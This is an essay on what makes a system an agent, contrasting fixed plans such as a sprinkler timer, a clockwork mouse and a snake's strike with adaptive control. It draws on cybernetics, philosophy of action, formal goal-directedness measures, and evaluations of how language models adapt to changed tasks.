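Language models are the most important test case. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so if every frozen policy fails the causal test, a language model fails too. But unlike a thermostat, a language model can be told that its actions have new effects.

Many experiments on language models test only whether they respond to the state of the world. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave eight models building tasks in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In another task, a tower of up to 15 blocks fell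 partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

These disturbances resemble the open window. After the tower falls, stacking one block on another still has the same effect. Even the random actions are a constant feature of the task, so a good rule can allow for them from the start. A frozen policy could therefore do well on both tasks.

Everitt and colleagues were measuring something else, namely how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal it has been given. They call this goal-directedness, although the word more often refers to how well a goal predicts behaviour. Their formula is

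(actual score − random score) ÷ (full-ability score − random score)

To estimate the full-ability score, they tested each model separately on the skills a task needs, such as measuring a block, and simulated how well it would do if it used those skills fully. Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model could average 18 cm given how well it measures. If it actually averages 17 cm, it scores two-thirds, because it achieved 2 cm of a possible 3 cm gain.

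Most of the models scored below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest to full marks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them.

The tests date from March and April 2025 and used one simple environment, and the scores don't measure any goals the models might have had besides the one in the prompt. But the method addresses a problem that also affects tests of agency. When a system fails to adapt, we can't tell from the failure alone whether it isn't pursuing the goal or is pursuing it but can't work out what has gone wrong.

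### Telling a model what has changed

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to rewiring the heater. They studied language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They took a task that a model had already solved and looked for an unstated assumption behind the solution, such as that the model could save files in a certain folder. They then changed the computer so that the assumption no longer held. They kept the altered task only if the old solution failed and some other solution worked.

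On one set of 140 tasks, seven models succeeded 84.1% of the time on average before the change and 53.4% after it. The researchers then reran the altered tasks, adding only a description of the change to the instructions, with no advice on what to do about it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models.

The computer was the same in both versions of the altered task, so the description must have changed what the models did. They succeeded more often, so the changes served the goal. The causal test is meant to detect this kind of change when an experimenter intervenes before planning. The comparison isn't a pure test of changed effects, because some alterations affected what a model could see or was allowed to do. Still, a thermostat could not have used the description.

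Models that got no description of the change could still discover it, but they differed greatly in how well they used what they found. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 noticed a change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. The models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry an approach that had already failed, much as the thermostat keeps running a heater that cools.

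The reversal is more literal in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). A model sees a series of cases, each described by several readings, and must choose one of four actions ranging from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which readings call for stronger action, and the model can run experiments to work out the rule. Partway through, without announcement, another reading replaces one of the relevant ones, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

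Wang and colleagues scored the models on a scale where random choices earn 0 and perfect choices earn 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. When the rule stayed the same, the average score across all the models was 6.2 points higher, though GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed. The weakest models gained less than a point because they had barely learned the original rule and had little to unlearn.

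A system can struggle with unannounced changes and still be an agent. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard psychological test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and some keep using the old rule. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) adapts the idea for language models by giving them many interchangeable software tools and silently changing which ones work. The models' behavior was linked to their capability.

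### A new rule, or the same rule reading a new sentence?

A sceptic can say that no rule has changed in any of these experiments. The weights are the same before and after, and they fix how the model responds to every possible text. On this view, the sentence describing the change is just another observation, like the temperature for a thermostat. Schulz and Scheuber similarly distinguish changes to a model's weights from changes that come from the text in front of it, where they write that the machine is unchanged and "the text is doing the work". Changes to the weights last, while those that come from the text vanish when a new conversation starts.

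That argument would also disqualify people if we described them in enough detail. The state of someone's brain on Monday morning and everything they then see and hear might determine what they do all week. We still say that someone who hears about the swapped pedals has adopted a new rule for driving. Commenting on the work of Kenton and colleagues, Leventov objected to the assumption that rules stay fixed within a single interaction, because an agent that can reflect and plan may switch its policy in response to one event. A language model that reads about a read-only folder and then works differently for the next fifty commands has changed its rule for that task, even if its weights are the same.

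But a thermostat can do a little of this too. Many have a switch marked "heat" and "cool". If the owner flips it after the electrician's visit, the thermostat will leave the machine off while the room is cold. Flipping the switch in effect signals that the machine now does something else. Few people would call the thermostat a proper agent for this, because its designers foresaw only that one change and built in the response to it.

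A language model differs from a thermostat with a switch in how many changes it can cope with, including ones that nobody prepared it for. MacDermott and colleagues call this the robustness of adaptation, and they put language models on the Gregorian rung because people can teach them things in the prompt. The difference is therefore one of degree, though it is very large.

Training strongly affects how far along that scale a model gets. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary computer tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unaltered test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, the model reached 59.8% on unaltered test tasks and 29.5% on altered ones. Its weights were frozen during testing in both cases. Training had given the model some of the ability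 to find a new rule, as well as a rule suited to one environment.

Even so, a model may change course for reasons other than the effects of its choice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coped well when researchers transformed its tasks without making them harder, but that also responded to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. In Kenton and colleagues' test, the experimenter guards against this by also removing the effects of the choice and checking that the response disappears. Singh and colleagues did not run that check, although a model reacting only to irrelevant cues would be unlikely to have succeeded more often.

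Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model could respond correctly to a read-only folder without working out any consequences, because people have written a great deal about that problem and the model could simply continue such text. They propose a version of the rat experiment for machines. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length to earn rewards, then make a reward worthless, either unannounced in a separate phase or by telling the agent. They would give no feedback during the final test, so the agent couldn't learn the answer from it. Schulz and Scheuber think behaviour alone would still settle little, and that researchers would also need to disable the suspected habit inside the network and see whether the agent started responding to the reward's new value.

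This doubt matters more for a definition that requires the system to represent the effects of its actions than for the causal definition. A model meets the causal definition if it reliably changes its choices when their effects change, in ways that serve a goal, whatever goes on inside it.

### Functional agency

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* defines *functional agency*, which requires three abilities: acting towards an objective, modelling outcomes and adapting. The actions must draw on information from the environment. Each ability comes in degrees. Adaptation, for example, can be contextual (responding to the current context), parametric (updating the rule itself) or, at the highest level, reflective, as when a person gives up on trial and error and looks for a general principle.

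The paper rates several systems on all three. A thermostat generates actions from the current temperature, but it has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt, so it lacks functional agency. A language model keeps track of a conversation and adapts to its context. Its model of outcomes gets the lowest grade, "association", meaning it has learned which responses go with which prompts. A robotic gripper that updates its grasping policy after successes and failures gets higher grades than the language model for both its model of outcomes and its adaptation.

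The low grade for language models dates from 2025. The results of Singh and colleagues fit a higher grade, since their models could find another way to reach the same goal when given only a description of a change. But if Schulz and Scheuber are right about how much a model can do by continuing familiar text, success on such tasks can't prove that the model represents the effects of its actions.

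The entry for self-driving cars shows a weakness in the distinction between responding to the state of the world and revising a rule. The paper credits such cars with contextual adaptation because they adjust their driving to environmental conditions. A wet road is one such condition, but it also changes how well the brakes work. If the car's designers included a rule for wet roads, braking early is a response to the state of the world. If the car detects that it is stopping too slowly and calculates a new braking distance, it is revising its rule, though a passenger might not be able to tell the difference.

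Under this definition, the timer is further from agency than the thermostat. Its actions don't depend on any information from the environment while it runs, so it has none of the three abilities, while the thermostat has the first. A fixed plan being executed is therefore further from agency than most frozen policies. Kenton and colleagues' yes-or-no classification doesn't capture this difference.

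The same language model may or may not count as an agent, depending on its job. If it controls the heater hour by hour and reads the thermometer, it can detect that the room is getting colder and switch the machine off. If it sends the timer a three-hour timetable and then stops, a message about the electrician will help only if it arrives before the timetable is sent, or if someone asks the model for a new one.

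## A snake's strike: movements that cannot be corrected once begun

A snake striking at a frog is much like a language model that has already sent off its timetable. The snake can use what it sees before it strikes, but nothing it sees afterwards. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) pointed out that the strike is probably too fast for a signal from the snake's eye to reach its muscles in time to change the movement. They still counted the strike as purposeful. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

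### Purpose with and without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified an object's behaviour by how it interacts with its surroundings, leaving aside its internal workings. They first distinguished *active* behaviour, in which the object supplies its own energy, from *passive* behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone, whose energy all comes from the throw. They called active behaviour *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as when the snake's jaws close on the frog.

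They then split purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change it along the way. A homing torpedo uses such signals, called feedback, but a snake's strike does not. They divided feedback behaviour further into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

Feedback helps most when the goal moves, but it can also cause failures. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply, overshoot further the other way and end up missing the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. A fixed plan never fails this way because it makes no corrections.

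The essay's closest example of a fixed plan is a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp, although it cannot sense light. Its behavior is active and purposeful but uses no feedback, and the clockwork mouse belongs in the same class. The sprinkler timer is harder to place because it is little more than a clock. Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that a clock's running is purposeful, since a clock has no final condition to reach. They also denied that a gun is purposeful, since people can fire guns at random.

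But people could also point the blind machine in a random direction. It seems to differ from a gun aimed at the lamp only in carrying its own motor. Both are connected with the lamp because somebody aimed them beforehand. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal "at some time". The snake gets them while it watches the frog, and the Sunday program gets them when it reads the forecast and looks up what the lawn needs, but the timer never gets any. So the watering on Thursday is purposeful if we count the program's work as part of the same behaviour. Otherwise it looks like clockwork.

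The classification also includes prediction only within feedback behaviour. This omission matters for fixed plans, because a system that cannot correct itself depends on prediction more than any other. In one of the essay's own examples, throwing a stone at a moving target takes what the essay calls second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Yet nobody can correct the stone's path after letting go of it. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that each of their divisions singles out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and other divisions were possible.

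### Pushing a system off course

A more recent test is based on how a system responds when disturbed while it runs, not on its aims or signals. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting conditions to a much smaller set of target conditions, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess can recover from interference. If someone overwrites the current guess halfway through, the program takes a different route but arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if its data were changed this way. Similarly, if someone removes a wall overnight, a team of builders with a blueprint will put up another the next day. A satellite does not recover in this way, because a small push sends it into a new orbit and it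 has no tendency to return to the old one.

An executor following a fixed plan usually behaves like the satellite. The builders meet the definition only because their blueprint describes the finished house and leaves the movements to them. If they instead had a list of movements to carry out blindfolded, and the house lost a wall, they would still try the next day to attach roof timbers where the wall had been.

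Some fixed plans can still withstand interference because of their surroundings. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, because it rolls to the bottom even if someone knocks it on the way. If a machine's entire plan is to push the ball over the rim, the ball will reach the bottom despite many kinds of interference, even though the machine never corrects its course. Flint writes that people can use their agency to "tip the world into such a basin and then let go". Such plans are worth searching for when the planner cannot make corrections later.

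The test therefore can't be used to determine whether the executor is an agent, and Flint does not offer it for that purpose, since trees are optimizing systems too. Flint also doubts that we can always pick out the part of a system that does the optimizing. Someone who works to make money needs a liver, but there is no answer to whether the liver is an optimizer for money, just as there is none to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, do divide fairly cleanly. A planner that has shut down and a timer that is still running are at least cleanly separated in time.

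Flint's square-root program gives some support to the idea that agency exists only at planning time. Many planners work similarly, improving a candidate plan until they can't improve it further. Such a planner would repair a half-finished timetable if someone scrambled it, but if someone changed "thirty-five minutes" to "five" after the timetable had reached the timer, the grass would get five minutes. Even during planning, though, the planner only restores a good timetable in the computer's memory and does nothing to restore the lawn, so this stage passes the test for a different target from the one the owner cares about.

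A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that it leaves out learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, which bacteria and a warming climate can't do. The Sunday program might qualify as an agent if it can find out what sort of garden it is dealing with, but the timer has no way to find out anything.

### Influence in both directions

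In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) measure how far influence travels each way between a system and its surroundings. They simulate a row of 210 cells, each on or off, that update according to their neighbours. They treat ten of the cells as the system, flip one cell, and compare what follows with an undisturbed run.

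This gives three numbers between 0 and 1. *X* is how much a change inside the system affects the surroundings, *Y* is how much a change in the surroundings affects the system, and *S* is how much of an internal change the system retains. One of their summary scores measures influence in both directions:

*B* = 2*S*√(*XY*)

Because the formula multiplies *X* by *Y*, the score *B* is zero whenever influence runs only one way. Suppose changing an entry in the sprinkler timer always affects the lawn and the entry stays changed, so *X* and *S* are both 1. Nothing that happens to the lawn affects the timer, so *Y* is 0 and *B* is 0. LuValle and colleagues describe strongly outward influence as characteristic of a source or an actuator, but do not settle whether this influence is beneficial.

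They also prove that, for one kind of task, a controller cannot do without influence in both directions. A challenge arrives at random, like the toss of a fair coin, and the controller has to produce a matching result. Information passes from the challenge to a sensor memory, from there to an action, and from the action to the result. If the controller fails with probability *ε*, and *ε* is below one half, each of the three links must carry at least

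1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

bits of information. In their worked example the three links have error rates of 10%, 5% and 10%, and the controller succeeds 78.8% of the time. The formula then requires about a quarter of a bit per link. A controller whose action ignores the sensor succeeds half the time, no better than guessing.

That looks bad for fixed plans, but the theorem assumes that nobody can predict the challenge. LuValle and colleagues say explicitly that the limit disappears if the challenge is predictable, if the controller has information beforehand, or if one response works in every case. Suppose a planner has a forecast that is right 90% of the time and acts through the same unreliable last link. Its plan succeeds when the forecast and the link both work, or when both fail:

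0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The fixed plan then outperforms the controller that senses the challenge as it arrives. The plan still needs information from the world, but gets it earlier.

For the same reason, the result depends on the period we look at. During planning, information flows in and nothing flows out, so *X* is 0 and *Y* is 1. During execution, *X* is 1 and *Y* is 0. If *S* is 1 throughout, *B* is 0 in each phase. But if we first average *X* and *Y* over the two phases, each is one half and *B* is 1. LuValle and colleagues use the same numbers to warn that an average can suggest two-way influence where no single situation contains any. They add that sensing and acting may legitimately happen one after the other, so the planner and timer together could still be regulating the lawn.

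They also do not treat two-way influence as proof of agency. A controller can strongly influence its surroundings, and be strongly influenced by them, yet reliably do the wrong thing. Reversing the controller's responses leaves all the information measures unchanged but cuts its success rate to 21.2%.

### A dart in the air

Philosophers have argued over similar cases for decades, although they usually ask whether something is an *action* and whose action it is. Once a player has thrown a dart, nobody is steering it, and Rosenblueth and colleagues would call its behaviour passive. The philosophical question is whether the dart's flight is still part of what the player is doing.

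Donald Davidson held that what someone does is intentional only if a suitable combination of a wish and a belief caused it. That account suits a planner, whose reasons come before the execution and cause it. But Davidson recognised that suitable reasons can cause the intended result in the wrong way. In one example, a shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The clockwork mouse's planner was similarly lucky in the case where it predicted neither the moved cheese nor the reversed wiring.

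Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that such cases trouble us because nobody is in control, and prefers Harry Frankfurt's account in *The Problem of Action* (1978). Frankfurt held that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it is happening, not because of what caused it. He calls behaviour purposive if some mechanism is ready to compensate for interference. A pupil widening in the dark is purposive but, as Carter explains, it isn't an action, since the person doesn't guide it.

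An agent can guide a movement without intervening in it. Frankfurt imagined a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and so never touches the controls. The driver is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so fairly effectively. Guidance also does not require sophisticated thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Frankfurt's spider as an example of goal-directed activity, which it distinguishes from intentional action.

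By Frankfurt's standard, the player guides the throw, but nobody guides the dart after its release. If no signal can reach the snake's muscles in time, the snake doesn't guide its strike either, yet it sounds odd to say that the strike merely happens to the snake. One could answer that the action includes watching and taking aim, which the snake does guide. But someone who accepts that answer needs a reason to reject it for a program that spends a few seconds aiming and then runs a sprinkler for a week. One possible reason is that the program leaves the execution to a separate timer, while the snake strikes with its own body.

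A puzzle in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Time of a Killing* (1971) offers another way to connect the throw with what follows. One duellist shoots another at dawn, and the victim dies at dusk. When did the killing take place? "At dawn" suggests that the victim died then, and "at dusk" suggests that the killer did something then. Thomson thought no short answer was fully satisfactory.

Davidson treated the shooting and the killing as a single action under two descriptions, and accepted some strange consequences. He wrote that when Hamlet, already fatally wounded, kills the king, he avenges his own murder among others. This implies that the king had already murdered Hamlet while Hamlet was still fighting. In *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, Bennett (1973) agreed that there is only one action but proposed that it gains a description later. The duellist's shot at dawn became a killing at dusk,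 when his opponent died. Similarly, a woman gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but nobody could have described the birth that way until he composed the opera around 1880.

Bennett's solution works well for the dart. The player's action ends with the throw and becomes the hitting of the bullseye when the dart lands. It also works for the garden, where what the program did on Sunday became the watering of a rain-soaked lawn on Thursday, and the program had nothing left to do on Wednesday. Bennett points out that if the killer had dropped dead at dawn too, it would clearly be wrong to say that he did anything to his victim later in the day. The program had likewise shut down before the watering began.

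So the running plan is the planner's doing in the sense that we can trace it to the planner's act and describe that act by its results, but the planner is no longer doing it. *Agents and their actions* makes a compatible distinction when it argues that agents cause the results of their actions but not the actions themselves. The wet lawn is one such result.

*Events, processes, and the time of a killing* (2020) attributes Thomson's puzzle to the mistaken assumption that there must be an event to date, and solves it by recognising processes as a separate category. This solution may suit a week-long timetable better than a shooting, because most of the timetable's steps are still to come when the planner finishes. But if the watering is a process that has been going on since Sunday, we still have to ask who, if anyone, is keeping it on course.

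### A hand on the tap

Suppose the owner stands by the garden tap on Thursday morning, watching the sprinklers and ready to turn them off. The timer follows the timetable as before. The owner sees that all is well and does nothing.

This case is like that of the coasting driver, and it is a serious problem for the view that agency exists only at planning time. The owner is ready and able to intervene, so by Frankfurt's standard the owner is guiding the watering while it happens. The causal test gives the same result. If the owner learned that the sprinklers were now spraying weedkiller, the owner would turn them off, so letting the timer run is a choice that depends on its effects. The owner makes that choice on Thursday, long after the program has shut down.

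The owner and the timer together follow a policy that uses observations, roughly "water as written unless something goes wrong". One could therefore argue that a supervised plan isn't fixed. But nobody has revised the timetable, and if nothing goes wrong, the timer opens the valve at the same minutes as it would with nobody watching. The supervised and unsupervised mornings then differ only in what would have happened if something had gone wrong.

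A better objection is that being able to stop something is only a weak form of guidance. A train passenger who can pull the emergency cord isn't driving the train. Frankfurt described guidance as a readiness to make adjustments that help the behaviour succeed, and the driver in his example could steer as well as brake. Stopping a plan usually prevents it from succeeding, but turning off the garden's water in heavy rain helps if the goal is a healthy lawn rather than keeping to the timetable.

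By a rough count, the program makes most of the choice even when the owner can stop it. If the program decides whether to water on each of seven mornings, it chooses among 2⁷ = 128 timetables. An owner who can only shut off the tap for the rest of the week has at most eight options, from stopping before the first morning to letting the whole timetable run.

Guidance is also harder to assign when more than one party can control what happens. In 1969, Frankfurt imagined someone who makes a choice unaided while another person stands by, ready to force the same choice if necessary. He still held the first person responsible. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this example conflicts with Frankfurt's own account of action as guidance. Like the coasting driver, the bystander is prepared and well placed to intervene, but we don't want to say that the bystander acted.

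The same worry applies to a spectator with a tray who could block the dart in mid-flight. Nobody would say that the spectator threw the dart, but if the spectator sees a child run in front of the board and doesn't use the tray, we would hold the spectator partly to blame for what happens. The same seems true of the owner, who didn't choose thirty-five minutes but does choose, minute by minute, to let them continue.

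This depends on the owner being awake, watching and quick enough. A spectator has only a fraction of a second to intervene after a dart is thrown, while an owner has many chances to intervene during a week's timetable. If the owner is asleep at six on Thursday, the tap still works but nobody is ready to turn it, so only what the program put into the timetable on Sunday guides that morning's watering.

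## A scripted triangle: judging agency from behaviour alone

Suppose all that remains of the sprinkler timer is a log of its waterings and a record of the weather. We can no longer run the causal test, but we could still ask whether assuming that something wanted the grass to be green makes the log easier to predict.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that kind of question into a calculation. They began with Dennett's distinction between two ways of explaining a system. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its supposed desires, given its supposed beliefs.

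The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The intentional stance works better for the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network simply reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. This approach doesn't require a system's rule to change, so a frozen policy can count as an agent, and perhaps a fixed plan can too.

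### Two explanations for a moving triangle

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A yellow triangle moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. An observer who sees its route considers two explanations.

One hypothesis is that the triangle is a *device*, which reacts mechanically. Its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead (a wall, one of the balloons or nothing). That makes 24 possible situations with four moves available in each, so there are 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. The observer also allows for devices that react partly at random.

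The other explanation is that the triangle is an agent heading for one of the balloons, each equally likely at the start. An agent usually moves along a shortest path to its balloon but sometimes makes a mistake. The observer doesn't know how often, and so averages over every possible error rate.

Each explanation is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the predictions of all the devices or all the agents it covers. The observer starts by treating the two mixtures as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule:

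P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The probability of any exact route is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report its negative natural logarithm. The explanation with the lower value predicted the route better, and a difference of *d* between the two values means odds of e^*d* to 1 in favour of that explanation.

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the negative log-probability of its route is 18.16 if it is treated as a device and 11.31 if it is treated as an agent. The difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the values are 18.01 for a device and 37.48 for an agent, which gives odds of nearly 300 million to 1 that it is a device.

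The method can still favour an agent when the route is inefficient. On another route, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The scores are 83.53 for a device and 72.04 for an agent, where lower scores indicate a better fit, giving odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detours.

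None of these figures depends on what was moving the triangle. In the simulator, the experimenter can make it follow any sequence of moves. If the experimenter scripted the shortest route to the magenta balloon, the triangle would have no more influence over where it went than the clockwork mouse has, but it would still score as an agent at 940 to 1.

The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. On one route, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns back towards another. Treating it as a device scores 64.5, and treating it as an agent that keeps the same goal scores 92.1. Lower scores are better, so the device explanation wins easily. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally change goals, the agent explanation won with a score of 30.3.

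### Adding scripts to the list

A fixed plan fits neither explanation. A device in Orseau and colleagues' experiments cannot count its moves, so it can turn whenever it meets a wall but cannot follow an instruction to turn left on the twelfth move. The calculation below adds a third explanation, that the triangle is following a script. The calculation is new, but it uses their published values for the other two explanations.

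With four possible moves at each step, there are 4^*k* scripts of *k* moves. If the observer treats them all as equally likely, any particular route has a probability of 1 in 4^*k*, and its cost is

*k* ln 4 ≈ 1.386*k*

The table compares this with the costs of the other two explanations for the three routes whose length Orseau and colleagues give.

| Route | Device | Agent | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
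| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 34.7 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.5 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.6 |

On the slow route, the script explanation scores 19.5 below the agent explanation, which is odds of nearly 300 million to 1 against the script. The gap would be the same if someone had typed in all 66 moves beforehand, and the observer would then confidently reject the true explanation.

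The observer favours the script explanation only when the moves are random. This doesn't show that the observer has recognised a script, because considering every script equally likely gives exactly the same predictions as assuming the triangle picks each of its four possible moves with equal probability. The script explanation is at a disadvantage because it must specify every move separately, while an agent's goal predicts many moves at once.

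Suppose a shorter route has 20 moves, only one move is best at each step, and the triangle makes the best move every time. Under the agent explanation, the route's probability includes a factor of ¼ for picking the right balloon out of four and a factor of 1/21 for averaging over the unknown error rate. The route's negative log probability is therefore at most ln 84, or about 4.4, under the agent explanation, compared with 27.7 under the script explanation.

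But real scripts are rarely arbitrary. The walls and balloons in this grid never move, so an author who knows the map can foresee everything an agent would encounter. Suppose the observer considers scripts by such an author, who wanted the triangle to reach a balloon and made mistakes as often as the agent would. This explanation gives every route the same probability as the agent explanation does, so no single route can show whether the moves were chosen in advance or one at a time.

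Watching the triangle more than once can help reveal a bad script. Suppose the triangle repeats the slow route exactly. The second run adds nothing to the script explanation's total, which stays at 91.5. The agent explanation has to account for the same detours again, so its total rises to roughly 140. A good script is harder to detect. If the triangle repeats the 20-move route, the agent explanation's total is still only about 5.1, far less than the script explanation's 27.7.

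The observer could also move the balloon between runs. If the triangle goes to the old position, it is probably following a script written before the move. If it goes to the new one, either it is choosing its moves as it goes or someone has written a new script. To interpret the result, the observer needs to know whether the balloon moved before or after the planning was done.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version of their method, in which the devices include every possible computer program. Each extra bit in a program's description halves its initial probability. Scripts then count as devices, because a program can list the moves. With four options, each move takes two bits, so listing the slow route takes 132 bits. This gives the same penalty of 91.5 in natural-log units, plus a little for the rest of the program.

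In that version, some of the programs contain planners, so a device can imitate any agent for a fixed extra penalty. This limits how strongly any evidence can favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

### A goal for every script

So far the observer has considered only four goals. If the observer may attribute any goals and beliefs to a system, even a pointless script counts as perfectly rational. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, report that for any deterministic behaviour there is some combination of goal and imagined surroundings that makes that behaviour the only best choice. They call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge to attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, citing Orseau and colleagues'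 work as an example.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove the result in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) by constructing suitable surroundings. The system's goal is to succeed at least once. At each step it has a three-quarters chance of success, provided that every earlier move was exactly what the behaviour in question requires. After a single departure, no later step can succeed. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually, while one that departs on its first move fails with probability ¼. One that departs on its 66th move fails with a probability of only 1 in 4⁶⁶, which is still worse than never departing.

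By this reasoning, the sprinkler timer behaves like an agent that believes its goal depends on thirty-five minutes of water at six on Thursday. McGregor and colleagues don't recommend explaining real systems this way. They suspect such explanations will rarely, if ever, be useful, and acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to rank explanations.

A partial answer is to compare explanations by their complexity. A goal of making exactly these 66 moves in this order takes as long to specify as the script itself, so an observer who penalises complex goals gains nothing by explaining the triangle's behaviour with that goal instead of a script. Reaching the blue balloon is a better explanation because it is much shorter to specify than the route.

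### How much does the goal help?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure this saving directly, using what they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, where entropy is a measure of randomness. Their example also uses a mouse, but this one can see its cheese and there is no ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes either towards it or away from it.

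To calculate the score, they first suppose that the mouse wants the cheese. For every success rate the mouse could have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. They then pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse actually does, and calculate how much better it predicts than random guessing.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

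(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable once we know its goal, so the first part is 0 and the score is 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

We can apply the measure to fixed plans by replacing the live mouse with a clockwork one that follows a card. Suppose the plan is always to go right, and someone places the cheese at random after the planner has written the card. The mouse then finds the cheese half the time. If we predict that it will go towards the cheese with probability *p*, our average score is ½ ln *p* + ½ ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is ½. That is the same as guessing at random, so the mouse scores 0. Its behaviour is completely predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict it.

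Now suppose the planner looks at the cheese before writing each card, and writes "right" when the cheese is on the right and "left" when it is on the left. The mouse always finds the cheese and scores 0.69, although it is still clockwork and can't see where it is going. If the planner relies on a forecast that is correct 80% of the time, the mouse scores 0.19, the same as a live mouse that sees the cheese and goes the wrong way one time in five. The measure therefore reflects how much information about the cheese got into the behaviour, whether before or after the mouse started moving.

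One odd consequence of this measure is that a planner whose forecast is always wrong also scores 0.69, because its mouse avoids the cheese every time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they note that one could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

When there are several choices, the highest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of options. For 66 moves with four options each, that is 91.5, which is also the amount of information needed to script the triangle's slow route. The two numbers match because both are measured relative to random guessing. A perfect score means that, once the goal is given, none of the moves need to be specified.

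MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the cliff than it intended. The best policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, but 16.8 when three did. The larger goal was easier to reach, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The wind would disrupt any fixed list of moves, because the agent would soon be in a square the list wasn't meant for. Environments like this make it easier to distinguish a script from an agent that responds to its position.

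### Right by accident

One of Kenton and colleagues' two objections to Orseau and colleagues' approach is that it can't work when a system has very few options, because a single choice between two actions already has the shortest possible description. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, for example, one such choice can score at most 0.69, so seeing the mouse go left or right once can shift the odds between goal-directed and random behaviour by a factor of at most two. Repeating the experiment solves this, provided the cheese isn't always in the same place.

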